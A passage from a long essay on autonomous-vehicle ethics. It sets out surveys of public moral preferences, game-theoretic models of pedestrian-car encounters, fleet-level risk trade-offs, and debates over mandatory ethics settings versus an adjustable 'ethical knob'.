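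Krügel also collects objections to these surveys. Harris thinks that questions of life and death should not rest on gut feelings about short imaginary stories. This objection is hard to answer for the Moral Machine, and also for the German survey, which participants typically finished in about four and a half minutes. Nyholm points out that surveys collect preferences without the arguments for and against them that ethics requires. Lundgren adds that the preferences may be bad, for example racist. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

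Several critics also expect attitudes to change once people have lived with AVs. This is a reason to repeat any survey rather than treat it as final, particularly one from 2021, when few participants can have encountered an AV in traffic.

The objections matter more for some decisions than for others. Somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth ten more centimetres of clearance for a cyclist, and moral argument alone is unlikely to produce a number. A designer would need a good reason to ignore a stable, well-informed public view on that. The objections are stronger when a majority wants to remove a protection that a minority depends on. In the earlier example of a town where all AVs pass cyclists in the same way, most people would vote for the close pass out of self-interest, at the expense of those who only cycle.

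Even a representative sample would not prevent this, because it would contain cyclists only in proportion to their numbers. Suppose nine-tenths of a town's people mainly drive and one-tenth mainly cycle, and 90 per cent of the drivers but only 10 per cent of the cyclists accept a given passing distance. A representative survey would show 82 per cent approval. Before relying on that figure, a designer should look at the cyclists' answers separately and find out why most of them said no.

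## What happens when people learn how the car behaves?

Surveys record what people think a car should do, but people on the street also watch how cars behave and adjust their own behaviour. If everybody knows that an AV will stop for anyone who steps into the road, more people may do so, and a rule that worked well in tests may work less well a year later.

### Playing chicken at a crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) uses this game to describe a pedestrian and a car competing for the same piece of road. The payoffs below are invented, and the pedestrian's comes first in each pair.

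| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | a = −10, −10 (collision) | c = 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian waits | e = 0, 1 | e = 0, 0 |

As in the earlier go-or-wait example, it is an equilibrium for either the pedestrian or the car to go while the other gives way. Millard-Ball observes that on most streets today pedestrians wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

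An AV that always stops removes the "car goes" column. The pedestrian then gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting, so she goes every time. Millard-Ball calls the result "pedestrian supremacy" and imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross at will, children play basketball in residential streets and cyclists ride in the middle of the lane. AVs might even cut in on one another, since the other car will brake.

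The prediction holds even if the car has no fixed rule. In the table, both sides choose at the same time, but on a street the pedestrian can move first. Once she is visibly in the road, the best choice for any car that ranks stopping above a collision is to stop.

Pedestrians still have to leave the car enough room to stop, as Millard-Ball notes. An AV at 50 km/h will hit somebody who steps out 10 metres ahead, however cautiously it is programmed. The risk of being hit therefore provides some deterrence that nobody has to program. It mainly discourages people from stepping out late, and does little to stop them stepping out early and making the car slow down.

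People must also be able to recognise an AV. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball says pedestrians may keep waiting while AVs share the streets with human-driven cars that look the same. Cyclists in the Salzburg focus group wanted to know whether a vehicle was driving itself, but telling them would make the car easier to exploit as well as easier to predict.

Some of this exploitation would only be pedestrians using a right of way they already had. Passengers would lose time, but pedestrians lose time now whenever they wait at a crossing where the car should have stopped. Millard-Ball leaves the response to planners, who could put up fences and fine jaywalkers to keep traffic moving, or design more streets around pedestrians.

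### Two kinds of car that look the same

Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (2026), propose a different remedy, putting two kinds of AV on the road. One gives priority to outsiders such as pedestrians and cyclists, stopping if necessary, and the other to its passengers. In the model, the delay from yielding counts as worse than a minor collision for passenger-protecting cars, so they go whatever the pedestrian does. In one numerical example, the penalty for a collision is 0.1 for either kind of car, while the penalty for yielding is 0 for the outsider-protecting car and 0.2 for the passenger-protecting car.

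The pedestrian knows how each kind behaves and how common it is, but cannot tell which kind is coming. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game, because she has to act on probabilities about what type of player she faces. Let p be the share of outsider-protecting cars. If she crosses, those cars stop and give her c, and the rest go and give her a. Her expected payoff is

pc + (1 − p)a = a + p(c − a).

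Waiting gives her e. Crossing is at least as good as waiting when a + p(c − a) ≥ e, which means

p ≥ (e − a) / (c − a).

With a = −10, e = 0 and c = 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Below the threshold, the model has one equilibrium, in which the pedestrian waits and both kinds of car go. At or above the threshold, that equilibrium still exists, because waiting is the pedestrian's best reply when all the cars go. There is also a second equilibrium, in which she crosses, the cars that protect outsiders stop, and the cars that protect passengers go. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that local customs may determine which one occurs.

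They advise policymakers to keep p "close to, but below 1", so that a few assertive cars discourage people from stepping out. With these payoffs, the advice can lead to collisions. If p is 0.95, crossing has an expected payoff of 0.45, which is better than waiting, but in one crossing in 20 the car does not stop. With p at 0.99, it would still be one in 100. To deter her, p has to stay below the threshold, not just below 1.

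The threshold changes if the model treats a collision as more realistically severe. If being hit were 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as getting across early is good, about one passenger-protecting car in 100,000 would be enough to make waiting the better choice. Pedestrians who worked this out would wait for every car, even on a street where 99 cars in 100 would have let them cross, so the considerate cars would never stop for anyone. Yoo and Slavkovik call this kind of outcome "AV supremacy" and want to avoid it too. As long as some passenger-protecting cars remain, neither of the model's equilibria lets pedestrians cross in front of traffic without collisions.

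Yoo and Slavkovik say in a footnote that passenger-protecting cars would obey the law in normal traffic and yield at marked crossings, and that their model concerns dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable. These limits make the cars less alarming but also weaken the deterrent. A pedestrian who steps out early enough for the car to stop has no reason to fear it, because it would fail to protect her only when it could not have stopped anyway.

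The model may describe today's traffic better than it supports the proposal. Suppose AVs and human-driven cars look alike, AVs always stop, and some human drivers are not looking. Then p is the share of vehicles that would reliably stop, and the danger comes from inattentive drivers. As AVs replace them, p rises until crossing becomes the better choice, as Millard-Ball predicted. The proposal would deliberately bring back a danger that AVs were supposed to remove.

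### Can a threat of injury be justified?

The best argument for the threat is that it hurts nobody if it works. People would wait as they do now, and passengers would get where they are going. Anyone who stepped out illegally would have created the danger, and Kauppinen holds that it is fairer for that person to bear the risk than for a bystander.

But the threat works only on people who know about it and can act on it. It does not deter a child chasing a ball, a person with dementia or a visitor from a town where all the cars stop. Suppose a busy street has 10,000 encounters a day between a car and a pedestrian, one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out regardless, and 1 per cent of cars do not stop. About 36 people a year would then walk in front of a car that could have stopped but did not, and most of those hit would be people the threat could never have influenced.

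Giving less weight to the risk of people who cause danger helps to decide who should be hit when somebody must be. It does not justify the idea here, because the car could stop and hit nobody, and the city gets only shorter journeys in return. The penalty is also random, since 99 in 100 people who do exactly the same thing are unharmed. A fine for jaywalking can be small, and an aggrieved driver can't impose it on a six-year-old.

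Human drivers already deter pedestrians from stepping into the road by being dangerous, and most people accept this danger as part of traffic. But nobody tells drivers to be inattentive in order to keep pedestrians out of the road. A manufacturer that programmed one car in a hundred not to stop for pedestrians would have chosen the resulting injuries, or at least a policy that works only if such injuries are possible.

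### Sequential chicken

A real encounter takes several seconds, and each side can watch the other and respond. Camara and Fox describe a model called sequential chicken that allows for this. A pedestrian and an AV approach the same point at right angles across a grid of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. Slowing down wastes time, but a collision is much worse.

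Let v(y, x) be the value of the game to the two players when the car is y squares from the meeting point and the pedestrian x. Each turn is then a small game with four possible results:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The computer works backwards from the final squares, where the outcome (who has passed, or a crash) is known. In the solution, when the two are equally far away, each yields with a probability that rises as they get closer. Usually one gives way, but occasionally neither does.

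The single-turn game in the first table has a similar solution. If each side goes with probability 1/11, neither gains by changing its own behaviour, and both go in one encounter out of 121. Camara and Fox (2020), in *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars*, conclude that a car whose only signal is its position must keep a small chance of a collision, because otherwise pedestrians have no reason to give way. They propose this as a solution to the freezing robot problem, in which an overly cautious planner cannot move at all.

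The model also predicts that the side with more to lose from a collision will yield more often. Camara and Fox point out that buying a large SUV can therefore be rational for a driver in a hurry, since others will make room for it, until they buy large cars too. They suggest that taxes could discourage this arms race. An AV that simply played the game well would get the same advantage over pedestrians, because they are easier to hurt.

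How firmly the car should press on depends on how people value time and safety, and experiments have produced very different estimates. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, only 11 per cent of their actions departed from the model's best play, but they behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay. In virtual reality, participants facing a simulated car cared so much about avoiding a collision that they gave time almost no weight. Camara and Fox attribute the laboratory result to the safe, competitive setting. An AV that used the laboratory figure would badly misjudge a real pedestrian.

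They don't recommend programming real collisions, which they call undesirable and unethical, and compare a death caused that way to premeditated killing. The equations also work with milder penalties that the car imposes more often, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or coming uncomfortably close.

To work out how close is uncomfortable, Camara and Fox define a zone in which the pedestrian has to trust the car. It lies between two distances:

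d_crash = v t_c + v² / (2μg) and d_escape = v t_p + w v / v_p.

Here v is the car's speed, w its width, v_p the pedestrian's speed, t_c and t_p their response times, μ the grip of the tyres and g gravity. A car closer than d_crash cannot stop in time. If the car is farther away than d_escape, the pedestrian can get across even if it doesn't slow down. For a car 2 metres wide at 18 km/h that responds in a tenth of a second and brakes at 8 m/s², and a pedestrian who takes a second to respond and walks at 1.2 metres per second, the zone between these distances runs from about 2 metres to about 13. A car could roll a little way into the zone to appear impatient and then stop.

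This is much better than a real threat of injury, but an older person may fall when a car startles them, and a child may not notice the hint. People may also stop feeling uncomfortable when the car approaches once they have learned that it always halts two metres away.

### Learning from one encounter to the next

People learn local driving habits quickly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents walk calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash.

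A simple rule shows how long such learning might take. If someone starts with no idea how often AVs stop and then sees n of them stop in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will stop is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate reaches the 10/11 threshold after nine stops. If the tenth car fails to stop, the estimate drops to 83 per cent, and it takes ten more stops in a row to get back to the threshold.

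With a = −1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, and the pedestrian would need to see 999 stops. Few pedestrians will see that many on their own. They can learn faster by watching other people, by reading about the cars, or by putting one foot in the road where they can still step back. Yoo and Slavkovik's model leaves out this learning because it covers a single encounter and its cars never learn.

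Two people who meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, since either can refuse to give way next time. An AV can respond to a pedestrian's past behaviour only if it recognises them, so it would have to keep records on everyone it passed. Camara and Fox think there is now enough data to model individuals whom cars meet repeatedly in one area, but they warn that this raises ethical questions and would need consent under European data-protection law.

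Taking turns gives a better result without any threat. In the table, a pedestrian and a car that alternate each get an average of 0.5 per encounter and never collide. Two strangers may find this hard to arrange, but a traffic light does it for any pedestrian and car.

### Planners that change what others do

A car can influence people through its movements within a single encounter as well as through its reputation. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that chooses the car's trajectory partly for how a human driver will respond. They first used recorded driving to estimate a reward function, a formula for what a human driver seems to want. The planner predicts that the driver will do whatever scores best on this formula given the car's move, and it picks the move whose predicted response suits the car's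 goals.

The software found several ways to signal without being told how. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other car would go first. In a user study, people mostly responded as intended. In later work by the same group, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car took actions such as inching into a junction to find out how attentive or aggressive drivers were. This worked significantly better than just watching them.

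Human drivers inch forward too, and backing up a little politely signals "after you". Pushing someone out of a lane is harder to justify. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated AV finds out whether the driver behind wants to go faster, then brakes in front of them until they change lanes. This may improve traffic flow, but it risks a rear-end collision, the most common type in California's AV crash reports, and the driver behind has not agreed to take part.

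*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that cars planning in this way were starting to become more aggressive. It proposed adding a penalty to the planner based on how much the car inconveniences another driver. The same penalty helped to explain recorded human driving, which suggests that people already give up some time for one another.

Social value orientation offers a more general adjustment. Psychologists use it to describe how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare, and they express it as an angle φ. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), the car maximises

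U = cos φ × U_self + sin φ × U_other.

When the angle φ is 0°, the car counts only its own interests. At 45° it counts both sides' interests equally, and at 90° it counts only the other side's. Suppose yielding delays the car by 4 seconds and saves a pedestrian 8. The car should yield if 8 sin φ exceeds 4 cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 27°.

In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues built this idea into a planner that weights everyone's rewards by the angle and treats a merge as a game in which one driver leads and the other responds, as *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. Including the angle also improved predictions of how human drivers would merge. But *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that human altruism varies too much to rely on, and trains AVs to steer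 traffic towards results that are better for the group. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) addresses the narrower task of inferring whether another road user intends to yield.

Crosato (2023), in *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, trained simulated cars at different angles. The system had no collisions in its tests, and its behaviour ranged from aggressive to extremely prudent. At 40° the car yielded in one example and drove on in another. The selfish car, at 0°, learned to distinguish pedestrians who would react to it from those who had not noticed it, so it could drive on in front of the first group and hold back for the second. Evidently, cars can take advantage of predictable people, as people can of predictable cars.

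Crosato compared two standard learning algorithms and found that cars trained with one stopped 30 per cent earlier and stayed 1.5 metres further from pedestrians than cars trained with the other. If a regulator specified only the angle, the engineers' choice of algorithm would still affect how much room pedestrians got.

Most of these planners also treat a person's preferences as fixed during the encounter, and they do not model a driver who has seen the same maneuver many times. If AVs always inch forward and then give way, people will learn to ignore the inching.

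### What people did on real streets

An early trial went much as Millard-Ball feared. The European project CityMobil2 ran autonomous minibuses in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. According to Camara and Fox, people worked out within days that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, and some began stepping in front of it on purpose, mostly for fun. A model that counts only time saved would not account for this motive. Novelty may explain part of the behavior, in which case it would become less common as people got used to the minibuses.

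People had longer to learn in two Norwegian trials. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, interviewed pedestrians and cyclists along shuttle routes in Oslo and the small city of Kongsberg. The shuttles drove at no more than 18 km/h, with a safety steward on board. The researchers expected people to be wary initially, then to start going ahead of the shuttles after two or three months. They thought people might later become considerate again because they were reluctant to bully a weak road user.

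They doubted that chicken was the right game. In chicken, each side would rather have both stand still than let the other through, whereas in a related game called Leader, each would rather let the other through. Most road users probably have the Leader preference, since a standoff wastes everybody's time. In both games, however, anyone who is sure the other will stop does best by going.

Cyclists in Oslo reported yielding to the shuttle less often over time, as predicted. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), their average rating fell from 6.65 in June 2019 to 4.31 in September. The share who said they never yielded rose from 3 to 30 per cent. The June group had only 32 cyclists, so 3 per cent was one person, and in each round researchers questioned whoever happened to be passing. Still, a drop this large in the average would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.014).

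Pedestrians in Kongsberg showed no such trend, and in one of three situations they reported yielding more often in September than in June. In both cities, most respondents said that people should give way to the shuttle and not force it to stop. Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that the prediction from game theory has limited support.

One of their explanations is consistent with the theory. In the game, people exploit the vehicle only once they are confident that it will yield. Between 15 and 25 per cent of respondents were unsure that the shuttle would stop, and video from Oslo showed that it often failed to yield when the rules required it to. Bjørnskau and colleagues also cite a German experiment in which people told that AVs would always yield tended to give way less. People might therefore exploit reliable shuttles more than unreliable ones.

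Other explanations are harder to reconcile with the theory. Walkers in a shared space may not care who goes first, because stepping aside takes almost no effort. In a small town, the passengers may also recognise them, whereas a cyclist in Oslo is quickly out of sight. People in Kongsberg see the town as a technology centre, and some residents told an interviewer that criticising the trial was not acceptable, so their answers may be more favourable than their behaviour.

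Robotaxis are faster and far more numerous. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This shows how easily people can stop a cautious car, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary pedestrians behave. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive in traffic. By August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company was deploying in 15 American cities, with more to come, so many more people can now learn how far the cars will yield.

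A car can be assertive without making the kind of threat in Yoo and Slavkovik's model. If it moves off promptly when it has priority and nobody is in its path, it makes its plan clear and can still stop if someone steps out. This fits the virtual-reality finding that pedestrians prefer a car that decides quickly. Assertiveness becomes a problem if the car gets slower to brake for a person already in the road. Measuring how hard and how late the car brakes for people would reveal this difference, which counting completed trips would miss.

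### What an equilibrium can justify

In an equilibrium, no road user can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The crossing game has one equilibrium in which pedestrians always wait and another in which cars always wait, so stability alone doesn't settle who should go first. Equilibrium analysis also takes everyone's bargaining position as given, including the advantage a two-tonne car has over a pedestrian.

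In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) use an experiment called the trust game to explain what the standard theory leaves out. One player has $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to a second player, who may return some. If both care only about money, the second player returns nothing, so the first hands back nothing. Real people usually give in both roles, probably because many think it wrong to take everything from someone who has just trusted them.

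Adding concern for others to the payoffs does not capture this, because the wrong depends on what the other person did earlier. Social value orientation also ignores that history. A car with an orientation of 45° gives the same weight to a pedestrian who has waited patiently as to one who jumped out to make it stop.

Conitzer and colleagues therefore want "moral solution concepts" that judge an action in light of earlier ones. In an example from Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, the computer first solves the game for selfish players. It then changes the second player's preferences and solves the game again. The second player now also wants the first to do at least as well as in the selfish solution, as long as he does too. If the first player hands over $50, the second wants to return at least $50, so the first can safely trust him.

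The idea also applies to a car that slows for a waiting pedestrian. Suppose she steps out because it slowed, and the planner then calculates that speeding up would make her jump back and save the car two seconds. If the car had not slowed, she would have stayed safely on the kerb. Speeding up would leave her worse off for having trusted the car, which is a reason not to do it even if the prediction is right and nobody gets hurt.

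The method covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened. It does not cover a pedestrian who faces two cars in a row and does not know what type the first one is. Conitzer and colleagues also note that game theory cannot represent the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it towards another, the two choices look identical in the game. They suggest labelling one action at each decision as passive, which for the train would be leaving the switch alone. A car that holds its speed as it approaches someone in the road also changes nothing, but if it hits her, most people would say the car killed her, so whoever assigns the label must first decide whether driving on needs a justification.

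## What changes when one rule governs many cars?

When a driver brakes too late for someone in the road, the mistake happens once, but if a designer writes it into an AV's software, every car that runs the software will repeat it until somebody changes the code. The designer is therefore choosing a policy rather than a single act. Davnall notes that designers have to choose a general design before they know how a crash will turn out, and that the design then goes into at least a full production run of cars.

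A policy has to respond in the same way to all situations that the sensors can't tell apart. Suppose an AV detects a low, pale shape ahead, classes it as plastic sheeting and brakes gently to avoid being hit from behind. Once in a million times, the shape is a person lying in the road. No single driver is likely to meet that case, but if the cars under one policy encounter 50 million such shapes a year, about 50 will be people. If hard braking for every shape would instead cause one neck injury per 100,000 encounters, it would injure about 500 people a year. The designer has to compare these two totals rather than decide separately how a car should respond to a person and to plastic sheeting, because the car can't distinguish between them.

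Different human drivers make different mistakes, but cars with the same software all misjudge the same kind of person, such as a wheelchair user who crosses more slowly than the software predicts. This repeatedly endangers the same few people, although a single update can fix the error in every car.

### Ten collisions in a billion passes

Most of a policy's effects come from ordinary driving. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that a manoeuvre may change any one person's risk only very slightly, but the trade-off will show up in statistics from thousands of cars driving millions of miles. Their statistical version of the trolley problem is how to divide such risks.

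Suppose an AV that passes a cyclist at its usual distance has 2 chances in 100 million of hitting her, and that leaving her slightly more room cuts this to 1 in 100 million. Nobody could notice the difference on one trip, but over a billion passes the expected number of collisions with cyclists falls from 20 to 10. If moving closer to oncoming traffic also raises the car's chance of hitting an oncoming car from 1 to 1.6 in 100 million, the expected number of those collisions rises by six. The designer knows roughly how many people each lane position will hurt, much as Foot's tram driver did, but not who they will be.

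The risk also adds up for someone who cycles to work. If 100 AVs pass her on each of 250 days a year, her chance of a collision at the usual distance is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 2 per cent over 40 years. The wider gap halves that risk. The six extra collisions would probably be spread across a much larger group of drivers, none of whom would see a comparable change in risk.

Crash statistics would take a long time to reveal any of this. A fleet of 10,000 AVs that each pass 20 cyclists a day would need nearly 14 years to make a billion passes, and even then 14 collisions would be unsurprising at either distance. It would be much faster to measure how much room the cars leave cyclists, which an inspector could do in an afternoon.

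Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one model of car whose accidents kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another whose ratio is one to seven. They ask whether society would accept the second car and whether many people would buy it. The ratios alone can't answer these questions, because they don't show how many people each car kills. If the first model kills 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians, and the second kills 1 and 7 over the same distance, the second is safer for both passengers and pedestrians. Ratios also depend on where people use the cars, since a city taxi meets more pedestrians than a car on a motorway.

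Regulators have dealt with a similar trade-off. Many banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Unlike a bull bar, a car's tendency to drive ten centimetres closer to cyclists can't be seen in a showroom.

In a second example, the total number of deaths stays fixed. Bracanović quotes it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Two companies sell AVs that eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, while the other's kill nine pedestrians for every passenger. If 200 deaths remain out of 1,000, the first company's cars kill 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians, and the second's kill 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians.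 Bonnefon and colleagues expect buyers to choose the second company, which would move 80 deaths from passengers to pedestrians without saving anyone overall.

### The car people praise and the car they would buy

The evidence for that expectation starts with six online surveys of Americans in 2015, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). Each participant received 25 cents. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how AVs should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), participants gave a median answer of 85.

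The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was already strong at five.

Support fell when participants thought about their own cars. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the AV with another person, in some cases a relative. They still rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

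The last two surveys asked about regulation. In the first, the 376 respondents on average opposed legally enforcing such sacrifices, though less strongly for software than for human drivers. In the second, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy an AV. The median rating was 59 if the government did not regulate the software and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties.

These answers came from people who had never been offered such a car and who were told that somebody would certainly die. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects public feeling at the beginning of a new issue and might not last.

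Later studies support parts of the result. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car, in some cases with the option of sacrificing themselves. Participants generally spared the greater number. This matches what people praised in the surveys, but the participants were in no real danger and didn't have to buy a car. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64 per cent said they would even sacrifice a child to save themselves.

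*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) is more useful for explaining the gap. It compared the views of passengers, pedestrians and observers, and found that perspective strongly determined what people wanted the car to do. The same person may think as an observer when judging AVs in general and as a passenger when shopping for one.

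The conflict may disappear when cars distribute small risks rather than certain deaths, as it did in the surveys by Krügel and Uhl. The evidence for the dilemma is therefore stronger for a car that would knowingly kill its owner than for one that gives cyclists ten more centimetres of room.

### What selfish cars cost their owners

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A simple calculation shows how AVs could create one. Suppose that in every moral dilemma, the car must let either its one occupant or two outsiders die. Suppose also that each person can expect to be the occupant in n of these dilemmas over a lifetime and an outsider in 2n, where n is tiny, perhaps one in a million. The table gives one owner's expected deaths.

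| | All other cars save the greater number | All other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car saves the greater number | n | 3n |
| Owner's car protects its occupant | 0 | 2n |

If all cars save the greater number, the owner dies in the n cases as an occupant and survives the 2n cases as an outsider. If all cars protect their occupants, the owner survives the n cases but dies in the 2n cases. A lone selfish owner is safe in both roles, because everyone else's car sacrifices its occupants to save the greater number, while a lone altruist is in danger in both.

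Whatever the other cars do, choosing the protective car lowers the owner's risk of death by n. But each time it saves the owner, the car kills two outsiders, which adds 2n to the expected deaths of other people. If everyone chooses the protective car, each person's risk is 2n instead of n, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used this argument in 2017 to defend a mandatory ethics setting, a single rule that the state imposes on all AVs. As Bracanović recounts it, even people willing to sacrifice themselves would notice that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch to selfish settings too. Gogoll and Müller want the government to hold manufacturers to an industry standard with one maxim, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

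The table supports them as long as people are outsiders more often than occupants. Someone who is an occupant in n dilemmas and an outsider in 0.5n has n expected deaths under the mandatory rule and 0.5n if all cars protect their occupants. For someone who never travels by car, the mandatory rule reduces expected deaths from 2n to 0. The rule is in the average person's interest in advance, which is the kind of justification Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin look for, but it is not in everyone's interest. The people who would lose by it spend the most time in cars, so they are the most likely to buy one.

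The argument also assumes that people respond only to their own risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* tested this by presenting the tunnel dilemma as a game for four owners, who each programmed a car without knowing the others' choices. In an illustrative set of payoffs, each owner gets 16 points if all four cars swerve into the wall and 8 if all four drive on into the pedestrians. If only one swerves, that owner gets 4 and the others get 12 each. By Gogoll and Müller's argument, everybody should drive on, but many participants did not.

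This is weak evidence against the claim that selfishness is inevitable. The researchers attached no points or money to the dilemma, so participants lost nothing by swerving, and the other "owners" were a computer script. Gogoll and Müller predict what happens after people have had time to see others take advantage of them. A short online session can't show whether the owner of a real car would stay generous for ten years.

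A bigger difficulty is that people can refuse to use AVs. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the ethical opt-out, and warn that even the best moral rule saves nobody if it keeps people from using the car. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some country, AVs would prevent 800 of them, and a mandatory setting would prevent five more. If the setting delayed the switch to AVs by one year, the delay would lead to 800 more deaths, as many as the setting would prevent in 160 years.

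These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion, because unavoidable dilemmas account for few crashes. A mandatory setting may not cause much delay, however. The surveys asked people about buying a car, but somebody who hires a robotaxi for ten minutes takes on a tiny fraction of n and probably never asks about its settings. A regulator could also phase in a common rule after most people relied on AVs, when refusing them would be less convenient.

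### A knob on the dashboard

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose leaving the choice to the passenger. Their knob has an altruistic mode that favours people outside the car, an impartial mode that counts everyone equally and an egoistic mode that favours the passenger. They worry that many people would refuse cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and that manufacturers free to choose would favour passengers because passengers are their customers. The knob applies only when the passenger's life is at stake. When the choice is between groups of outsiders, the car should always minimise deaths.

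For uncertain outcomes, a sliding scale replaces the three modes. A setting x between 0 and 1 is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of an outsider's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90 per cent chance of killing an outsider. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the outsider's chance of death were only 70 per cent, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although an impartial car would still swerve because the passenger's risk is lower.

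The car multiplies each option's score by the number of people that option puts at risk. If the first example had four passengers and two outsiders, swerving would score 1.20 and driving on 0.72, so the car would drive on.

The same formula gives the knob setting above which the social dilemma arises. With one occupant against two outsiders and certain death either way, swerving scores x and driving on scores 2(1 − x), so the car protects its occupant only if x is above two-thirds. An owner who chose 0.6, valuing their own life at one and a half times a stranger's, would still get the outcome in which everyone's expected deaths are n. A regulator could cap the knob at 0.6, which would let people favour themselves in close cases without raising total expected deaths in cases like this one. In dilemmas with one person on each side, the cap would still allow some extra deaths.

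Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for a selfish setting. Suppose n is one in a million per year and people would pay $10 to avoid that risk, which values a life at $10 million. The selfish setting is then worth $10 a year to its owner and does $20 of harm to others. Most people would give it up if the surcharge were $20. But somebody who valued their own life at more than $20 million would still pay, so a surcharge, unlike a cap, could let the richest owners keep the protection while pedestrians bore the risk.

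Critics object to having an adjustable ethics knob at all, as Lin (2014) does in *Here's a Terrible Idea*. Bracanović expects most passengers to choose selfishly, which would increase total deaths, and adds that people on the pavement haven't agreed to die so that a stranger's car can avoid hitting a truck. The objection about consent applies fully to the egoistic mode, but less strongly to a modest preference for oneself, which most people would forgive in a human driver.

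### Programming the car in advance

People may choose less selfishly if they set the knob in advance. Yoo and Slavkovik report that in experiments de Melo and colleagues published in 2019, people were more likely to make cooperative and fair decisions when they programmed an AV beforehand than when they decided in real time. This weakens the assumption that owners with a free choice will all end up in the bottom right corner of the table.

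The finding may not apply when lives are at stake. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the 2019 work used a dilemma with no direct risk to anybody's life. It is easier for people to give up a small benefit for the group than to agree that their car may kill their child. Respondents to the 2015 surveys also considered their decisions in advance, yet they were reluctant to buy the altruistic car.

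Contissa and colleagues see an advantage in letting a driver change the knob's setting for each trip, for example when a child is on board. But that would bring back some of the pressure of deciding in the moment, and owners could leave the car on an impartial setting for inspection and switch it to egoistic afterwards. If advance programming makes people more cooperative, they should choose a setting once a year, for example when they renew their insurance.

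### No setting at all

Bracanović rejects both the knob and the mandatory rule, and wants AVs to have no rule for choosing one human life over another. He accepts that a mandatory rule would prevent the most deaths. But he objects that it takes a moral decision away from the individual, which a German ethics commission called "very paternalistic", and that it treats whoever dies as a mere means of saving others.

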